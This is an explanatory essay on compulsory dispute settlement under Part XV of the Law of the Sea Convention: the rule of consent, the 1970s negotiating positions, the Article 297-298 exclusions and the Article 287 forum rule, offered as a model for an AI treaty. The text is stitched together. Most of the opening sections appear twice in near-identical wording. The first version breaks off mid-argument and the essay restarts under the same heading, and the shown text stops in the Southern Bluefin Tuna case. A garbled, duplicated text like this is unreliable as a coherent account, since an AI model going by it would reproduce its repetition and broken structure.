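# Compulsory dispute settlement and opt-outs in the Law of the Sea Convention, and their use as a model for an AI treaty

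## Why did states accept compulsory courts for the law of the sea?

The main treaty on the use of the oceans is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, or the Convention). States negotiated it between 1973 and 1982, and it entered into force in 1994. It now has about 170 parties, including the European Union. It covers how far from shore a state's authority reaches, who may fish, drill, sail or lay cables in which waters, and how states must protect the marine environment. Part XV (Articles 279 to 299) deals with disputes. Unusually, a state that joins agrees in advance that any other party may take it to a court or an arbitral tribunal over most disagreements about the treaty, and that the ruling will bind it. Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction. In return, the state gets some choice of court and may exclude a short list of sensitive subjects from binding rulings.

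### The rule of consent

Unlike a domestic court, an international court can hear a claim against a state only if that state consents. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which sat between the world wars, stated this rule in 1923, when it declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia because Russia would not take part. The American lawyer Louis Sohn (1983) quotes the passage in *Peaceful Settlement of Disputes in Ocean Conflicts*: "no State can, without its consent, be compelled to submit its disputes" to any kind of settlement.

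Membership of the United Nations does not change this. Every member is a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court for disputes between states. Oxman (2021) points out in *Choice of Forum for Settlement of Law of the Sea Disputes* that this alone does not give the Court power to hear a case against any of them. National courts are little help either, because foreign states usually have immunity there. So two governments can read the same treaty in opposite ways and, in Sohn's account, each can claim forever that it alone is right.

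A state can consent after a dispute has arisen, by agreeing with its opponent to put that one case to a court. It can also consent earlier, through a treaty clause such as the one in the Genocide Convention of 1948 that lets parties take disputes about that treaty to the ICJ. Or it can make a declaration under the "optional clause", Article 36(2) of the ICJ's Statute, accepting the Court's jurisdiction in general towards any other state that has made the same declaration.

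According to *The Settlement of Disputes* (Gautier, 2014), the optional clause began as a compromise between governments that wanted the earlier Permanent Court to have compulsory jurisdiction and governments that did not. At the United Nations' *61st Plenary meeting* (1976), part of the law of the sea negotiations, Turkey's delegate said that only a third of the parties to the Statute had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Cuba's delegate added that those states had attached such wide reservations about their domestic affairs that the clause was almost meaningless. A state can also withdraw its acceptance, as the United States did with effect from 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it (Kindt, 1989, *Dispute Settlement in International Environmental Issues*).

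The same rule applies to a treaty on artificial intelligence. If one government believed that another was training a model in breach of agreed limits, no international tribunal could hear the complaint without prior consent. The Convention is a natural precedent to study because rival powers accepted binding settlement there during the Cold War, for waters in which their navies operated and from which they drew fish and oil. Kindt was already recommending Part XV in 1989 as near-standard wording for other treaties, above all environmental ones. However, he put treaties on military matters in a special category, and an AI treaty could easily cover both military and non-military matters.

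### The zones

The Convention divides the sea into zones, and a good part of the argument over courts was an argument about one of them.

| Zone | Where it lies | Who may do what |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from shore | The coastal state is sovereign, but foreign ships may pass through peacefully |
| Exclusive economic zone (EEZ) | Beyond the territorial sea, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from shore | The coastal state controls fishing, energy and other resources; all states may sail, fly over and lay cables |
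| Continental shelf | The seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further where the natural shelf continues | The coastal state alone may exploit minerals and other seabed resources |
| High seas | The water beyond every EEZ | All states may sail, fly over and fish |
| International seabed | The seabed beyond every continental shelf | No state may claim it; an international authority regulates mining |

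The EEZ was largely new, and it is legally awkward because two states hold different rights in the same water, whereas on land one state normally holds all the public powers over a place. Willem Riphagen, who spoke for the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg at the United Nations' *60th Plenary meeting* (1976), based his case for compulsory settlement on this. He argued that the sea has no natural boundaries, so states have to draw them, and that no abstract rule can fit every coastline. The text would therefore stay vague, and somebody would have to decide the concrete cases.

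### From an optional protocol to a package deal

States had tried a voluntary approach before. In 1958 a conference in Geneva produced four conventions on the law of the sea. Oxman notes that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, had proposed compulsory arbitration for disputes over high-seas fishing and compulsory ICJ jurisdiction for disputes over the continental shelf. For general use, governments adopted an optional protocol, a side treaty that each state could choose whether to sign. By Gautier's count 38 states accepted it, and nobody has ever brought a case under it.

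Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang (2018), in *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties*, would class the 1958 protocol as an opt-in mechanism, under which a state has no duty to go to court unless it formally accepts one. Under an opt-out mechanism, the duty applies to every party that does not take a formal step to escape it. Much of the struggle of the 1970s was over whether a state that took no formal step should be bound.

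The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973, aimed to write a single treaty covering nearly every law of the sea issue. Coastal states would get control of resources out to 200 miles, while states with large fleets would keep their freedom to sail through and fly over those waters. Delegates treated these concessions as a package so that no state could accept one and refuse the other. Article 309 protects the package by barring reservations and exceptions unless another article of the Convention expressly permits them.

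But a ban on reservations does little if each party can later escape its concessions by reinterpreting them. Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, the Conference's president, made this point in a memorandum of March 1976, writing that dispute settlement would be "the pivot upon which the delicate equilibrium of the compromise must be balanced". *Compulsory Jurisdiction as the DNA of LOSC Dispute Settlement* (Oude Elferink, Georgoula and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage but credits it to Tommy Koh, who became president only later. Sohn writes that governments that had always refused binding settlement dropped their opposition because they feared such reinterpretation.

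States did not accept compulsory courts quickly. Nine of them, including Australia, Singapore and the United States, had proposed an early scheme in the United Nations' *Working paper on the settlement of law of the sea disputes*. Amerasinghe drew on the work of an informal group of lawyers and delegates for a negotiating text in July 1975. When the full Conference debated that text in April 1976, Brazil's delegate complained that the Conference had never endorsed the group. Tunisia's delegate said that many developing countries had been unable to take part in such groups.

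Some states also wanted to return to an optional protocol. China wanted one so that each country could decide for itself whether to accept the procedures. Romania wanted one too, as did Mauritius at the United Nations' *62nd Plenary meeting* (1976). Romania argued that an optional protocol would let more states support the Convention. Sohn, however, had warned in a 1975 article, quoted in *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* (2021), that leaving disputes to a protocol might put ratification, and even signature, at risk. Both arguments were guesses about participation, and the only real evidence was the 1958 protocol. Colombia's delegate cited the poor results of 1958 as a reason to put the procedures into the treaty itself. Italy's delegate wanted them there so that any state accepting the rules on the sea would also have to accept the rules on disputes.

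The side that wanted compulsory dispute settlement in the main text won, so every party to the Convention accepts Part XV by joining. A state that wants to escape it completely has to leave the Convention, which is a much bigger step than withdrawing a declaration under the optional clause.

### Who wanted what

The United States was among the strongest advocates of compulsory courts. Oxman, who helped to shape its position, describes the aim as stopping the spread of unilateral claims to the sea that threatened free movement around the globe. A navy can contest such a claim by sailing through the waters, but a tribunal was a cheaper supplement that any state could use. The United States had also been in disputes that it could not take to a tribunal. Sohn mentions its quarrels with Latin American states over fishing and with Canada over an Arctic pollution zone, in which even a powerful country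 could not properly protect its citizens and ships against governments that refused adjudication. In 1976 the US delegate asked for a system that covered all parties and all parts of the treaty, with a few narrow exceptions, and said that he was not prepared to leave out the economic zone.

Many coastal developing countries insisted that disputes over the economic zone be excluded from compulsory settlement. Kenya's delegate could accept compulsory settlement of disputes over what the Convention meant, but not of disputes over how Kenya applied it in its own zone. He foresaw constant harassment, with his government losing time and money before foreign tribunals, and he suspected that litigation might become a pretext for turning the zone into an international one. Brazil, which had claimed a 200-mile territorial sea six years earlier, was willing to consider an economic zone instead. But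 it refused even to negotiate from Amerasinghe's text, which in its view served certain major maritime powers. Mauritius held that only national courts should hear disputes arising in the zone.

Brazil and Mauritius wanted compulsory jurisdiction for the international seabed, and Kenya declared itself committed to it "in appropriate situations". But all three opposed outside review of powers that they were only just gaining.

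The Soviet Union had traditionally opposed third-party settlement of any kind. According to an American statement reproduced in UNCLOS Debate's *Dispute Resolution*, it changed its position because it was a major maritime power and would benefit from a check on coastal states. The statement argues that the Convention benefits the United States, so it is not a neutral source, but its explanation is consistent with Poland's 1976 speech, which favoured a binding system and objected to special treatment for the jurisdiction of coastal states. Not all socialist countries agreed, however. Mongolia still insisted that both sides must consent to each case, and Romania said the same of arbitration.

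China's delegate objected on principle, saying that unconditional acceptance of a court's compulsory jurisdiction would place the court above the sovereign state. Cyprus's delegate supported compulsory courts out of the same concern for sovereignty. He said his country was small and militarily weak, so it needed impartial application of the law. He argued that courts would protect the sovereignty of weak states by preventing strong ones from imposing their will, and that self-imposed limits were a small sacrifice when the alternative was "the law of the jungle".

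### Free choice of court

Even the governments that wanted binding rulings could not agree on who should give them. Some trusted the ICJ, but the delegate of Trinidad and Tobago said that it lacked the confidence of a considerable number of states and had been largely unemployed as a result. The ICJ also posed a technical problem because only states can be parties before it, and the new treaty would involve a seabed authority, mining companies and what is now the European Union.

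Sohn lists which forum each group of states preferred. Japan and the Netherlands preferred the ICJ. France, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred arbitration, in which the parties help pick the judges for a single case. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted special commissions of technical experts. Most African and several Latin American states supported a new permanent court, which became the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

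Oxman's account of this quarrel includes two lunches. At the first, Manfred Lachs, a judge and former president of the ICJ, tried to persuade him that a new tribunal was a bad idea. Oxman replied that without one the Conference would probably never agree on compulsory jurisdiction. Lachs thought that compulsory jurisdiction might not be worth creating a new tribunal. The second lunch was with Guy Ladreit de Lacharrière, the head of the French delegation, who disliked standing courts altogether. Oxman suspects that this was partly because of the recent ICJ cases against France over its nuclear tests.

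An informal meeting at Montreux in 1975 produced a compromise under which each state would name the forum it accepted, and an opponent would have to sue it there. But Lacharrière wanted France to be able to take a case to arbitration as well, whatever forum the other side had named, and he told Oxman that nobody in Paris would mourn if the negotiations failed. The final text lets a state choose among the ICJ, ITLOS and two kinds of arbitration, and it meets France's demand by sending a case to arbitration when the two sides have chosen differently.

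Supporters of compulsory settlement gave up little by letting states choose among tribunals, because they needed every dispute to have some tribunal and cared much less which one. The choice removed objections to particular courts, but it did not satisfy governments that objected to all of them.

### A closed list of exclusions

For those governments, the Conference had to limit what a tribunal could hear. Amerasinghe's 1975 text already contained an article on exceptions, which he called an attempt to compromise between "extreme and conflicting views" on the economic zone. According to Kindt, delegates agreed on the basics of dispute settlement fairly early but did not resolve the articles on limits and exceptions until much later.

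Article 297 automatically exempts some of coastal states' decisions about fish and scientific research in the EEZ from binding rulings, but tribunals can still rule on disputes over navigation, overflight and cables there. Coastal states thus kept judges away from the issues they cared about most, while maritime states could still bring the disputes that mattered most to them. Article 298 also lets a state make a written declaration excluding disputes about sea boundaries, historic claims to waters, military activities, certain law enforcement and matters before the UN Security Council. Article 309 prevents states from adding other subjects to this list.

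The debate of April 1976 suggests that there would have been no compulsory system without these exclusions. The conference was trying to proceed by consensus, and Kenya called the general scheme unacceptable while Brazil refused to accept it even as a starting point. Both later joined the Convention, as did China, Romania and Mauritius. Speeches in the middle of a negotiation are bargaining positions, and some of these governments might have settled for less. But governments that distrusted courts were not the only ones that wanted exclusions. The American statement on the UNCLOS Debate site describes the United States as a main proponent of compulsory settlement for conflicts "other than those involving military activities".

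The contrary view is that the exclusions removed the disputes for which states most needed a court. Several delegations made this objection before the text was final. Riphagen saw no justification for any of the proposed exceptions. Italy's delegate thought them contrary to the whole purpose of the system, since they would allow one party to impose its interpretation on the others. Nigeria's delegate feared that so many exceptions would erode the system. Spain's delegate said that if waters under national jurisdiction were excluded and the international seabed had its own tribunal, the general system would cover only the high seas.

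Cyprus expressed this worry most concretely. Its delegate argued that boundary disputes between neighbours should be the last to be exempted, because they can escalate into military confrontation, and that a judge is needed even more when the rule for drawing boundaries is as vague as "equitable principles". The finished Convention contains both the vague rule and the exemption he warned against. Articles 74 and 83 require neighbours to aim for an "equitable solution" in the EEZ and on the continental shelf, and Article 298 lets either of them refuse a binding ruling on the boundary.

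I find the two views less opposed than they look, because they concern different disputes.

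## Why did states accept compulsory courts for the law of the sea?

The main treaty on the use of the oceans is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, or the Convention). States negotiated it between 1973 and 1982, and it entered into force in 1994. It now has about 170 parties, including the European Union. It covers how far from shore a state's authority reaches, who may fish, drill, sail or lay cables in which waters, and what states owe the marine environment. Its rules on disputes, in Part XV (Articles 279 to 299), are unusual because a state that joins agrees in advance that any other party may take it to a court or an arbitral tribunal over most disagreements about the treaty, and that the ruling will bind it. Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction. In return, the state gets some choice of court and may exclude a short list of sensitive subjects from binding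 rulings.

### The rule of consent

Unlike a domestic court, an international court cannot hear a claim against a state without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which sat between the world wars, stated this rule in 1923, when it declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia because Russia would not take part. *Peaceful Settlement of Disputes in Ocean Conflicts* (Sohn 1983) quotes the court's statement that "no State can, without its consent, be compelled to submit its disputes" to any kind of settlement.

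Every member of the United Nations is a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court for disputes between states, but that alone gives the Court no power to hear a case against any of them, as Oxman (2021) points out in *Choice of Forum for Settlement of Law of the Sea Disputes*. National courts are little help either, because foreign states usually have immunity there. Two governments can therefore read the same treaty in opposite ways and, as Sohn puts it, each can claim forever that it alone is right.

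A state can consent after a dispute has arisen, by agreeing with its opponent to put that one case to a court. It can also consent in advance through a clause in a treaty. Parties to the Genocide Convention of 1948, for instance, may take disputes about that treaty to the ICJ. Or a state can declare under the "optional clause", Article 36(2) of the ICJ's Statute, that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general towards any other state that has made the same declaration.

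The optional clause began as a compromise between governments that wanted compulsory jurisdiction for the earlier Permanent Court and governments that did not (Gautier, *The Settlement of Disputes*, 2014). At the United Nations' *61st Plenary meeting* (1976), part of the law of the sea negotiations, Turkey's delegate said that only a third of the parties to the Statute had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Cuba's delegate added that those states had attached such wide reservations about their domestic affairs that the clause was almost meaningless. A state can also withdraw its acceptance, as the United States did with effect from 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it (Kindt, *Dispute Settlement in International Environmental Issues*, 1989).

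The same rule would apply to a treaty on artificial intelligence. If one government believed that another was training a model in breach of agreed limits, no international tribunal could hear the complaint without prior consent. The Convention is a natural precedent because rival powers accepted binding settlement in it during the Cold War, for waters where their navies operated and from which they took fish and oil. In 1989 Kindt recommended Part XV as near-standard wording for other treaties, especially environmental ones. But he treated treaties on military matters as a special category, and an AI treaty could easily cover both military and non-military matters.

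### The zones

The Convention divides the sea into zones, and much of the argument over courts was about one of them, the exclusive economic zone.

| Zone | Where it lies | Who may do what |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from shore | The coastal state is sovereign, but foreign ships may pass through peacefully |
| Exclusive economic zone (EEZ) | Beyond the territorial sea, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from shore | The coastal state controls fishing, energy and other resources; all states may sail, fly over and lay cables |
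| Continental shelf | The seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further where the natural shelf continues | The coastal state alone may exploit minerals and other seabed resources |
| High seas | The water beyond every EEZ | All states may sail, fly over and fish |
| International seabed | The seabed beyond every continental shelf | No state may claim it; an international authority regulates mining |

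The EEZ was largely new, and it is legally awkward because different states hold different rights in the same water, whereas on land one state normally holds all the public powers over a place. Willem Riphagen, who spoke for the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg at the United Nations' *60th Plenary meeting* (1976), based his case for compulsory settlement on this. He argued that states have to draw boundaries at sea because there are no natural ones, and that no abstract rule can fit every coastline. He concluded that the text would stay vague and somebody would have to decide the concrete cases.

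### From an optional protocol to a package deal

States had already tried making dispute settlement optional. In 1958 a conference in Geneva produced four conventions on the law of the sea. Oxman notes that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, had proposed compulsory arbitration for disputes over high-seas fishing and compulsory ICJ jurisdiction for disputes over the continental shelf. Governments settled for an optional protocol, a separate treaty that each state could choose whether to join. By Gautier's count 38 states accepted it, and no state has ever brought a case under it.

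The 1958 protocol was what *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) calls an opt-in mechanism, so a state that took no action had no duty to go to court. Under an opt-out mechanism, every party has that duty unless it formally opts out. Much of the struggle in the 1970s was over whether states that took no action should be bound.

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973, set out to write one treaty covering nearly all of the law of the sea. Coastal states would get control of resources out to 200 miles, while states with large fleets would keep their freedom to sail and fly through those zones. Delegates treated these concessions as a package so that no state could accept one and refuse the other. Article 309 protects the package by barring reservations and exceptions unless another article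 of the Convention expressly permits them.

But a ban on reservations does little if each party can later interpret its own concessions away. Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, the Conference's president, made this point in a memorandum of March 1976. He wrote that dispute settlement would be "the pivot upon which the delicate equilibrium of the compromise must be balanced". Oude Elferink, Georgoula and colleagues (2023), in *Compulsory Jurisdiction as the DNA of LOSC Dispute Settlement*, quote the passage but credit it to Tommy Koh, who became president only later. Sohn says that governments that had always refused binding settlement dropped their opposition partly because they feared this kind of reinterpretation.

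States were slow to drop their resistance to compulsory courts. Nine states, including Australia, Singapore and the United States, had proposed an early scheme in the United Nations' *Working paper on the settlement of law of the sea disputes*. Amerasinghe then drew on the work of an informal group of lawyers and delegates for a negotiating text in July 1975. When the full Conference debated that text in April 1976, Brazil's delegate complained that the Conference had never endorsed the group. Tunisia's delegate said at the United Nations' *62nd Plenary meeting* (1976) that many developing countries had been unable to take part in such groups.

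China, Romania and Mauritius wanted an optional protocol, as in 1958. China wanted each country to decide for itself whether to accept the procedures, and Romania argued that a protocol would let more states support the Convention. But Sohn had warned, in a 1975 article that *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* (2021) quotes, that leaving disputes to a protocol might put ratification, and even signature, at risk. Both arguments were guesses about participation, and the closest evidence was the 1958 protocol. Colombia's delegate cited the poor results of 1958 as a reason to put the procedures into the treaty itself. Italy's delegate wanted them there so that no state could bind itself to the rules on the sea without also accepting the rules on disputes.

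That side won, so Part XV is in the main text and every party accepts it by joining. A state can escape it completely only by leaving the Convention, which is a much bigger step than withdrawing a declaration under the optional clause.

### Who wanted what

The United States was among the strongest advocates of courts. Oxman, who helped to shape its position, says the aim was to stop the spread of unilateral claims to the sea that threatened free movement around the globe. A navy can contest such a claim by sailing through the waters, but a tribunal could supplement this with less effort, and any state could use it. Washington also knew from experience the disadvantage of having no tribunal. Sohn mentions its quarrels with Latin American states over fishing and with Canada over an Arctic pollution zone, in which even a powerful country could not properly protect its citizens and ships against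 governments that refused adjudication. In 1976 the US delegate asked for a system that covered all parties and all parts of the treaty, with a few narrow exceptions, and said he was not prepared to exclude the economic zone.

Many coastal developing countries wanted to exclude disputes over the economic zone from compulsory settlement. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Kenya's delegate could accept compulsory settlement of disputes over what the Convention meant, but not of disputes over how Kenya applied it in its own zone. He expected those disputes to bring constant harassment and cost his government time and money before international tribunals, and he suspected that litigation might become a pretext for turning the zone into an international one. Brazil, which had claimed a territorial sea of 200 miles six years earlier, was willing to consider an economic zone instead.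 But it refused to negotiate from Amerasinghe's text, which in its view followed the wishes of certain major maritime powers. Mauritius held that only national courts should hear disputes arising in the zone.

Even these governments supported compulsory jurisdiction in some cases. Brazil and Mauritius wanted it for the international seabed, and Kenya declared itself committed to it "in appropriate situations". But they opposed outside review of powers they were only just winning.

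The Soviet Union had traditionally opposed third-party settlement. According to an American statement on the *Dispute Resolution* page of the website UNCLOS Debate, it changed its position because it was itself a major maritime power with an interest in such a system. The statement is advocacy for the Convention's benefits to the United States, but its explanation is consistent with Poland's 1976 speech, which favoured a binding system and objected to special treatment for the jurisdiction of coastal states. Not all socialist countries agreed. Mongolia still insisted that both sides must consent to each case, and Romania took the same position on arbitration.

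China's delegate objected on principle in the United Nations debate, saying that unconditionally accepting a court's compulsory jurisdiction would place that court above the sovereign state. Cyprus supported compulsory courts, also out of concern for sovereignty. Its delegate said that his country was small and militarily weak, so it needed law that someone would apply impartially. He argued that courts would protect the sovereignty of weak states by preventing strong ones from imposing their will. He considered self-imposed limits a very small sacrifice when the alternatives were anarchy and "the law of the jungle".

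### Free choice of court

Even the governments that wanted binding rulings could not agree on who should give them. Some trusted the ICJ, but the delegate of Trinidad and Tobago told the United Nations meeting that a considerable number of states lacked confidence in it and that it had gone largely unused as a result. The ICJ was also unsuitable for some disputes because only states can be parties before it, while the new treaty would involve a seabed authority, mining companies and what is now the European Union.

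According to Sohn, Japan and the Netherlands preferred the ICJ, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred arbitration, in which the parties help pick the judges for a single case. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted special commissions of technical experts. Most African and several Latin American states supported a new permanent court, which became the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

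Oxman recalls two lunch conversations about this quarrel. At one, Manfred Lachs, a judge and former president of the ICJ, tried to persuade him that a new tribunal was a bad idea. Oxman replied that without one the Conference would probably never agree on compulsory jurisdiction. Lachs thought that compulsory jurisdiction might not be worth creating a new tribunal. The other lunch was with Guy Ladreit de Lacharrière, the head of the French delegation, who disliked standing courts altogether. Oxman suspects that this was partly because of the then-recent ICJ cases against France over its nuclear tests.

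An informal meeting at Montreux in 1975 had produced a compromise under which each state would name the forum it accepted and an opponent would have to sue it there. Lacharrière wanted France to be able to sue by arbitration as well, whatever forum the other side had named, and he told Oxman that there would be no day of mourning in Paris if the negotiations failed. The final text met France's demand. A state may choose among the ICJ, ITLOS and two kinds of arbitration, and if two opponents have chosen differently, the case goes to arbitration.

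Supporters of compulsory settlement could easily agree to let states choose a tribunal, because they needed every dispute to have one and cared much less which one it was. The choice removed objections to particular courts but didn't satisfy governments that objected to all of them.

### A closed list of exclusions

For those governments, the Conference had to limit what a tribunal could hear. Amerasinghe's 1975 text contained an article on exceptions, which he called an attempt to compromise between "extreme and conflicting views" on the economic zone. By Kindt's account, the delegates agreed on the basics of dispute settlement fairly early but resolved the articles on limits and exceptions much later.

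Article 297 automatically exempts some of coastal states' decisions about fish and scientific research in the EEZ from binding rulings, while disputes over navigation, overflight and cables there can still go to a tribunal. Coastal states thus kept much of their fisheries policy out of court without denying maritime states binding rulings on navigation. Article 298 lets a state exclude further disputes by written declaration. These concern sea boundaries and historic claims to waters, military activities and certain law enforcement, and matters before the UN Security Council. Under Article 309, no state can add other subjects to the list.

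The debate of April 1976 suggests that there would have been no compulsory system without these exclusions. The conference was trying to proceed by consensus, but Kenya called the general scheme unacceptable and Brazil would not accept it even as a starting point. Both later joined the Convention, as did China, Romania and Mauritius. Speeches in the middle of a negotiation are bargaining positions, and some of these governments might have settled for less. But a leading advocate of courts also wanted exclusions. The American statement on UNCLOS Debate describes the United States as a principal proponent of compulsory settlement for conflicts "other than those involving military activities".

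The contrary view is that the exclusions removed the disputes for which states most needed a court. Several delegations argued this before the text was final. Riphagen saw no justification for any of the proposed exceptions. Italy's delegate thought they were contrary to the purpose of the system because they would let one party impose its interpretation on the others. Nigeria's delegate feared that so many exceptions would erode the system. Spain's delegate said that if waters under national jurisdiction were excluded and the international seabed was left to its own tribunal, the general system would cover only the high seas.

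Cyprus's delegate expressed this worry most concretely. He argued that boundary disputes are a poor choice for an exemption because they can escalate into military confrontation, and that a vague rule for drawing boundaries, such as "equitable principles", makes the case for a judge even stronger. The finished Convention comes close to the combination he warned against. Under Articles 74 and 83, neighbours must aim for an "equitable solution" when drawing boundaries in the EEZ and on the continental shelf, but under Article 298 either can refuse a binding ruling on the line.

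The exclusions may well have been necessary for states to accept compulsory dispute settlement, but they still limited the system substantially. They also did not persuade every state to support the Convention. Turkey, which had asked in 1976 for a list of exceptions as comprehensive as possible, voted against the Convention in 1982. The United States had obtained much of what it wanted on disputes, but it rejected the rules on seabed mining. It also voted against the Convention and has never joined.

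## How does a dispute reach a tribunal, and which tribunal hears it?

Under Part XV, a state that has joined the Convention can sue another party only if the two have a dispute about the Convention, have exchanged views on how to settle it, and have not agreed on another procedure that takes priority. If these conditions are met and no exclusion under Article 297 or 298 applies, Article 287 determines which court or tribunal hears the case.

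UNCLOS's *Part XV Settlement of Disputes* gives priority to agreement between the parties. Article 279 obliges them to settle their disputes peacefully, and Article 280 lets them choose any peaceful means at any time. Compulsory jurisdiction is the fallback if they cannot agree.

### A dispute about the Convention

Articles 286 and 288 cover "any dispute concerning the interpretation or application of this Convention". Interpretation is about what an article means, and application is about whether a state's conduct complied with it. In 1976 Kenya's delegate wanted to separate the two and stop judges from deciding disputes about application in the economic zone, but the final wording covers both.

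A state can easily show that such a dispute exists. In 2001 Ireland sued the United Kingdom over radioactive discharges into the Irish Sea from a plant at Sellafield that made mixed oxide (MOX) nuclear fuel. In *The MOX Plant Case* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2003), the arbitrators found that there was a dispute about the Convention because the two governments had taken different legal positions on it.

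A claim must also arise under the Convention itself. Article 293 lets a tribunal apply other compatible rules of international law, but it does not let the tribunal rule that a state has broken another treaty. The MOX arbitrators called this a "cardinal distinction". Ireland had relied partly on OSPAR, a 1992 treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic. The arbitrators warned that claims arising directly under other treaties might be inadmissible, but found that Ireland's case arose substantially under the Convention.

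Under Article 288(2), the Convention's courts and tribunals can hear disputes under other treaties on related subjects if those treaties provide for it. The 2023 agreement on marine life beyond national jurisdiction does so, as Kunoy (2024) notes in *Dislodging the compulsory dispute settlement mechanism*.

### Talking first

Article 283 requires the two sides to exchange views promptly on how to settle the dispute, by negotiation or otherwise. Under Article 284, either side may also propose conciliation, in which a commission suggests terms, but the other may refuse. If the claim depends on an injury to a private person or company, Article 295 may require them to try the defendant state's courts first.

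Tribunals have not allowed a reluctant government to abuse a duty to talk by talking forever. In the Philippines' South China Sea case against China, the tribunal held in 2015 that one side's insistence on negotiating indefinitely could not displace the "backstop of compulsory, binding procedures". Kunoy also quotes the lawyer Nigel Bankes for the general rule that a state may stop negotiating once it concludes that the possibilities of settlement are exhausted.

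But if the two states have agreed on another way to settle the dispute, Article 281 or 282 applies. Under Article 282, if their agreement lets either side obtain a binding decision elsewhere, that procedure replaces Part XV. Article 281 covers agreements to use any peaceful means, including those that lead to no binding result. Part XV then applies only if the chosen means have failed and the agreement "does not exclude any further procedure".

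Article 282 can decide the forum before Article 287 applies. Somalia sued Kenya at the ICJ over their sea boundary, although neither had chosen that court under Article 287. Both had accepted its jurisdiction under the optional clause, and in 2017 the ICJ held that this counted as an agreement under Article 282.

### The forum rule

Where no such agreement exists, Article 287 works like a small algorithm:

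1. Look up which forums each state has accepted by written declaration. It may name one or more of ITLOS, the ICJ, arbitration under Annex VII and special arbitration under Annex VIII.
2. If a state has no declaration in force that covers the dispute, treat it as having accepted Annex VII arbitration.
3. If both states have accepted the same forum, the case can go only there.
4. If they have not, the case can go only to Annex VII arbitration.

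The two states can agree to use a different tribunal. Disputes about mining the international seabed follow separate rules and go mainly to a chamber of ITLOS, regardless of which tribunals the states chose in their declarations.

An Annex VII tribunal normally has five members, who sit for one case. Annex VIII also provides for tribunals of five, but they hear only disputes about fisheries, the marine environment, scientific research, or navigation, including pollution from ships and dumping. The parties choose the members, preferably from lists of experts that international organisations keep for each field. These tribunals are close to the technical commissions that the Soviet Union and its allies had wanted. Two governments can also agree to ask an Annex VIII tribunal only to establish the facts, and its findings are then conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise.

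Three pairs of states show how the rule works. Their declarations are in ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 287*.

Denmark and Norway have each chosen the ICJ and nothing else. A dispute between them can go only to the ICJ.

The United Kingdom has chosen the ICJ too, but Ireland has made no declaration and so counts as having accepted Annex VII arbitration. Because their choices differ, Ireland's case over the MOX plant went to an Annex VII tribunal. It would have gone there even if Ireland had chosen ITLOS, as Tanzania has, because the two countries' choices would still have differed.

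Ukraine and Russia have both chosen Annex VII arbitration as their basic procedure and Annex VIII for the four technical fields. Russia's declaration dates from the Soviet signature of the Convention. A dispute between them about a seabed cable would go to Annex VII arbitration, and one about ship pollution would go to Annex VIII. Neither declaration has a rule for a dispute that involves both kinds of subject. Ukraine started cases against Russia in 2016 and 2019, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* lists both as Annex VII arbitrations.

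The rule is less clear when states name several forums. Italy accepts ITLOS and the ICJ equally, and has declared that it has therefore chosen "the same procedure" as any state that has named either one. The Netherlands takes the same view, but adds that if its opponent also accepts both courts without ranking them, the Netherlands counts as having chosen only the ICJ. Without a tie-break like this, the claimant could presumably choose either court.

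Some states make a declaration for a single case. Article 287 allows a declaration at any time, so a state can wait until it has a dispute and then choose a forum its opponent has already accepted. Italy had already chosen ITLOS when Panama accepted it for their dispute over the detained tanker Norstar. Leaving a forum takes longer, because a declaration stays in force for three months after a state gives notice of revocation. Revocation does not affect a case that has already begun.

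A state also cannot avoid every forum by rejecting one. Cuba, for example, declared only that it does not accept the ICJ. As Article 287 is worded, Cuba has therefore not chosen a forum, so a claimant can take it to Annex VII arbitration, the default.

### When the defendant stays away

A defendant cannot block a case under Annex VII of UNCLOS by refusing to take part. The claimant appoints one of the five arbitrators. If the defendant does not appoint another within 30 days, or the two sides cannot agree on the remaining three within 60 days, the claimant can ask the president of ITLOS to make the missing appointments. The case then goes ahead without the defendant, although the tribunal must still check its own jurisdiction and whether the facts and the law support the claim.

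A government that boycotts the case therefore loses influence, because it gives up its own appointment and its say over three others. For an Annex VIII tribunal, each side appoints two members, and the UN Secretary-General makes any appointments still missing.

### Who decides, and whether anyone can appeal

A defendant will often argue that the tribunal has no power to hear the case. Article 288(4) leaves that question to the tribunal, because otherwise any defendant could stop a case by objecting.

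Under Article 296, a tribunal's decision is final and the parties must comply with it, but it binds only them and only for that dispute. Annex VII allows no appeal from an arbitral award unless the parties agreed to one in advance. If they later disagree about what the award means or how to carry it out, either party can ask the same tribunal to decide.

Under these rules, if a tribunal misreads the limits of its own power, no higher court can correct the mistake, and later tribunals can only decline to follow it. This became important with the first award under Part XV.

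### Southern Bluefin Tuna and exclusion by implication

Australia, Japan and New Zealand manage southern bluefin tuna under a 1993 treaty. In the late 1990s Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its agreed catch, and the other two objected. None of the three had made a forum declaration, so in 1999 Australia and New Zealand started an Annex VII arbitration. They also asked ITLOS for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that it can make before the arbitral tribunal is formed.

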